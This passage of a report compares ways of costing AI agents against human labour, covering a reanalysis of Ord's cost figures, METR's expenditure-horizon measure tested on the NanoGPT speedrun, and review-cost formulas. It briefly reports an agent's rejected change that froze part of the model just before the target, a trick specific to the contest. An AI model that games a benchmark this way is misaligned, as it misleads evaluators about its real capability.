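A cost cap shortened this horizon, but for models released since 2024 the horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months whether the cap was a quarter of the human cost, 1/32 of it, or absent.

### Why the two methods disagree

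Ord divided the budget needed to reach a given horizon by that horizon, whereas the reanalysis divided the cost of each completed task by the cost of having a human do the same task. Ord's figure can be much larger because success on long, expensive tasks helps to raise the fitted horizon.

Suppose an agent completes two-hour tasks for $3 each and a few eight-hour tasks for $40 each, and its fitted horizon is two hours. With a cap of $5 per task, it would complete just as many two-hour tasks but none of the eight-hour ones, which would shift the curve and might lower the fitted horizon to 90 minutes. The agent therefore needs a $40 budget to reach a two-hour horizon. Ord's method divides that $40 by two hours to get $20 an hour, but the agent's two-hour tasks cost $1.50 an hour.

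GPT-5 shows the same effect in METR's data. Its successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. In the reanalysis, the overstatement ranged from 9 to 64 times across models. An error that varies this much between models could create or hide a trend.

The reanalysis is therefore better evidence on what agents cost compared with people. But it still counts mainly successful runs, and an agent at its 50% horizon fails as often as it succeeds. If failed runs cost the same as successful ones, the cost per success is 6% of the human cost instead of 3%. If they cost ten times as much, it is 33%. Including failures raised the median for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but made little difference for most other models.

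The evidence on spending caps is a little weaker. The strictest caps excluded some models, so the trends under those caps are based on fewer models. The author also applied the caps after the runs had finished, and an agent that knew its budget might have worked differently. The prices were rough because METR's data gave only total tokens, so the author assumed an equal split between input and output. These problems could easily change the 3% figure, but they could hide a large rise only if they grew or shrank steadily from one generation of models to the next.

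Ord commented on a draft of the reanalysis but doesn't appear to have published a reply. He had earlier described the finding more cautiously, as "weak evidence of a noisy trend", in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion of his essays. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that Ord considered only models that were the best available at their release, so his figures don't show how much cheaper the same performance later becomes.

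Both analyses leave open the possibility that budgets matter. An agent that costs 3% as much as a person would still be cheaper with ten times the budget, and it might then complete longer tasks. To find out, a tester would have to raise the same agent's budget and compare the extra results with what a person could have achieved for the extra money.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a human achieve equal improvement on a problem. Below that budget, paying for the agent yields more improvement, and above it, paying a person does. This assumes that agents make quick progress at first and then slow down sooner than people do.

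If *s*_A(*x*) and *s*_H(*x*) are the improvements that an agent and a human achieve with a budget of *x*, then

expenditure horizon = the largest *x* at which *s*_A(*x*) ≥ *s*_H(*x*)

The time horizon records only success or failure and omits the agent's budget. The expenditure horizon uses the size of each improvement and measures both human and agent costs in dollars. The agent's costs include its tokens and the experiments it runs.

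METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

#### What a human improvement costs

METR first estimated what people spend to make the training 1% faster. In interviews, two frequent contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six of their records, for a combined improvement of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussions. Those estimates were too low for the six records, so METR raised them all by 58%, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

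This figure is very uncertain. The language model estimated 7 hours for one record that its contributor remembered as 40 hours of reading and experiments. METR also left out about 500 hours that one contributor had spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That comes to 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work for the six records.

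#### Six agent runs

METR then had agents based on six models start from a record set in March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 H100 processors for its experiments. Experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

All the agents seemed to make progress, but training times vary randomly, so an agent that tries many versions will eventually find one that looks faster by luck. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions. If 650 changes had no effect and each was timed with a typical error of 0.2%, the luckiest would appear to make training about 0.6% faster.

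To correct for this, METR reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished, which gave them expenditure horizons of zero. The other four agents had horizons of between $600 and $3,300. The best two were Claude Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5% faster by the end of its run, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster.

Some of these gains would be hard to use. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change froze part of the model just before it reached the target, a trick so specific to this contest that it would probably fail elsewhere. With only the acceptable changes, the final gains were about 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5.

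#### How much the human estimate matters

METR recalculated the two best horizons with different assumptions about the cost of human work. Dividing each horizon by the human cost of a 1% gain gives the improvement at which the agent and the human were equal.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
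| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Raising the human cost from $1,000 to $2,500 multiplies Opus 4.8's horizon by more than 27. METR argues that the ranking of agents and the size of the gain should be less sensitive to the human cost than the horizon is. That holds in the lower two rows, but in the top row GPT-5.5 is ahead and both gains are much smaller. The $14,400 figure is more than METR spent on any run, so it must rest on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have kept its final gain without improving on it.

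The conclusion that these agents contributed little on their own is more reliable than any particular estimate of their horizons. METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 worth of work into the speedrun, many times the best agent's horizon.

METR thinks its scaffold was wasteful, because the agents had constant access to far more processors than the human contributors used. But cheaper experiments alone wouldn't have changed the result much. At $2,500 per 1%, a 1.5% speedup is worth $3,750 of human work, so Opus 4.8's horizon couldn't have exceeded that amount without a larger speedup.

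#### Limits of the measure

The expenditure horizon suits problems with a clear numerical goal and steady progress. If people go months without progress and then make a breakthrough, nobody can draw a reliable curve for what their work achieves. METR tested agents working alone, and a person using an agent might do better than a person or an agent alone.

The result also depends on which record the agent starts from. Other agents had already contributed to the speedrun by March 2026, so some easy improvements may have been gone. But when METR tried starting from a November 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 applied later improvements that it already knew about, which would have made its horizon look too long. A company could also train a model on the contest itself.

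The measure stops working if an agent beats a human at every budget, because the two curves then never cross and the horizon has no finite value.

### Savings, ratios and rework

Two agents can have the same expenditure horizon but offer very different value for money. Suppose a person needs $2,500 for each 1% gain. Agent A achieves a 1% gain for $100 and then makes no more progress. Agent B achieves 0.5% for $500, reaches 1% only after spending $2,500 in total, and then also makes no more progress. Both agents are level with the person at $2,500.

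In a review of possible measures, METR describes two that would distinguish these agents. One is the cost saving, the largest difference between what a person would charge for a result and what the agent spends on it. The other is the ratio of the human cost of reaching a fixed score to the agent's cost of reaching it.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expenditure horizon | $2,500 | $2,500 |
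| Cost saving | $2,400 | $750 |
| Human cost divided by agent cost, for a 1% gain | 25 | 1 |

Agent B saves the most at $500, when it has done work that a person would charge $1,250 for. It makes financial sense for a buyer to stop using it there and pay a person to continue, provided that the remaining improvements are no harder for the person to find. The cost saving is the measure closest to what this buyer wants to know. The ratio still works when agents beat people at every budget, but it depends on the chosen score.

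None of the figures in that table includes the cost of checking the agent's work. GDPval, a 2025 benchmark of professional tasks, does include it. As METR describes them, GDPval's speed and cost figures combine how often a model's work wins against an expert's with the time and cost of producing it, having an expert review it, and having a person redo it when necessary. A simple version of the calculation for one attempt is

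expected cost = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the cost of running the model, *R* is the cost of the review, *w* is the chance that the work is good enough and *H* is the cost of having a person do the task.

For example, suppose an expert charges $400 for a report, the model costs $2, a review costs $60 and 40% of the model's reports are good enough. If the expert has to replace the rest, the expected cost per report is 2 + 60 + 0.6 × 400, or $302. That is only about a quarter less than the expert's fee, even though the model costs 200 times less than the expert. If fewer than 15.5% of the model's reports were good enough, it would be cheaper not to use the model. Raising its success rate from 40% to 60% would save $80 per report, while making it free would save $2.

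The same formula works with time in place of money, and review time can then decide whether an agent is worth using for small jobs. In the test on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review an agent's attempt. With reviews of that length, even an agent that worked instantly would save time on a fix that takes a maintainer 5 minutes only if it succeeded more than 70% of the time. For a two-hour job, a 3% success rate would be enough. Easy fixes were usually quicker to review than the average, so the true threshold for the 5-minute job is probably lower than 70%.
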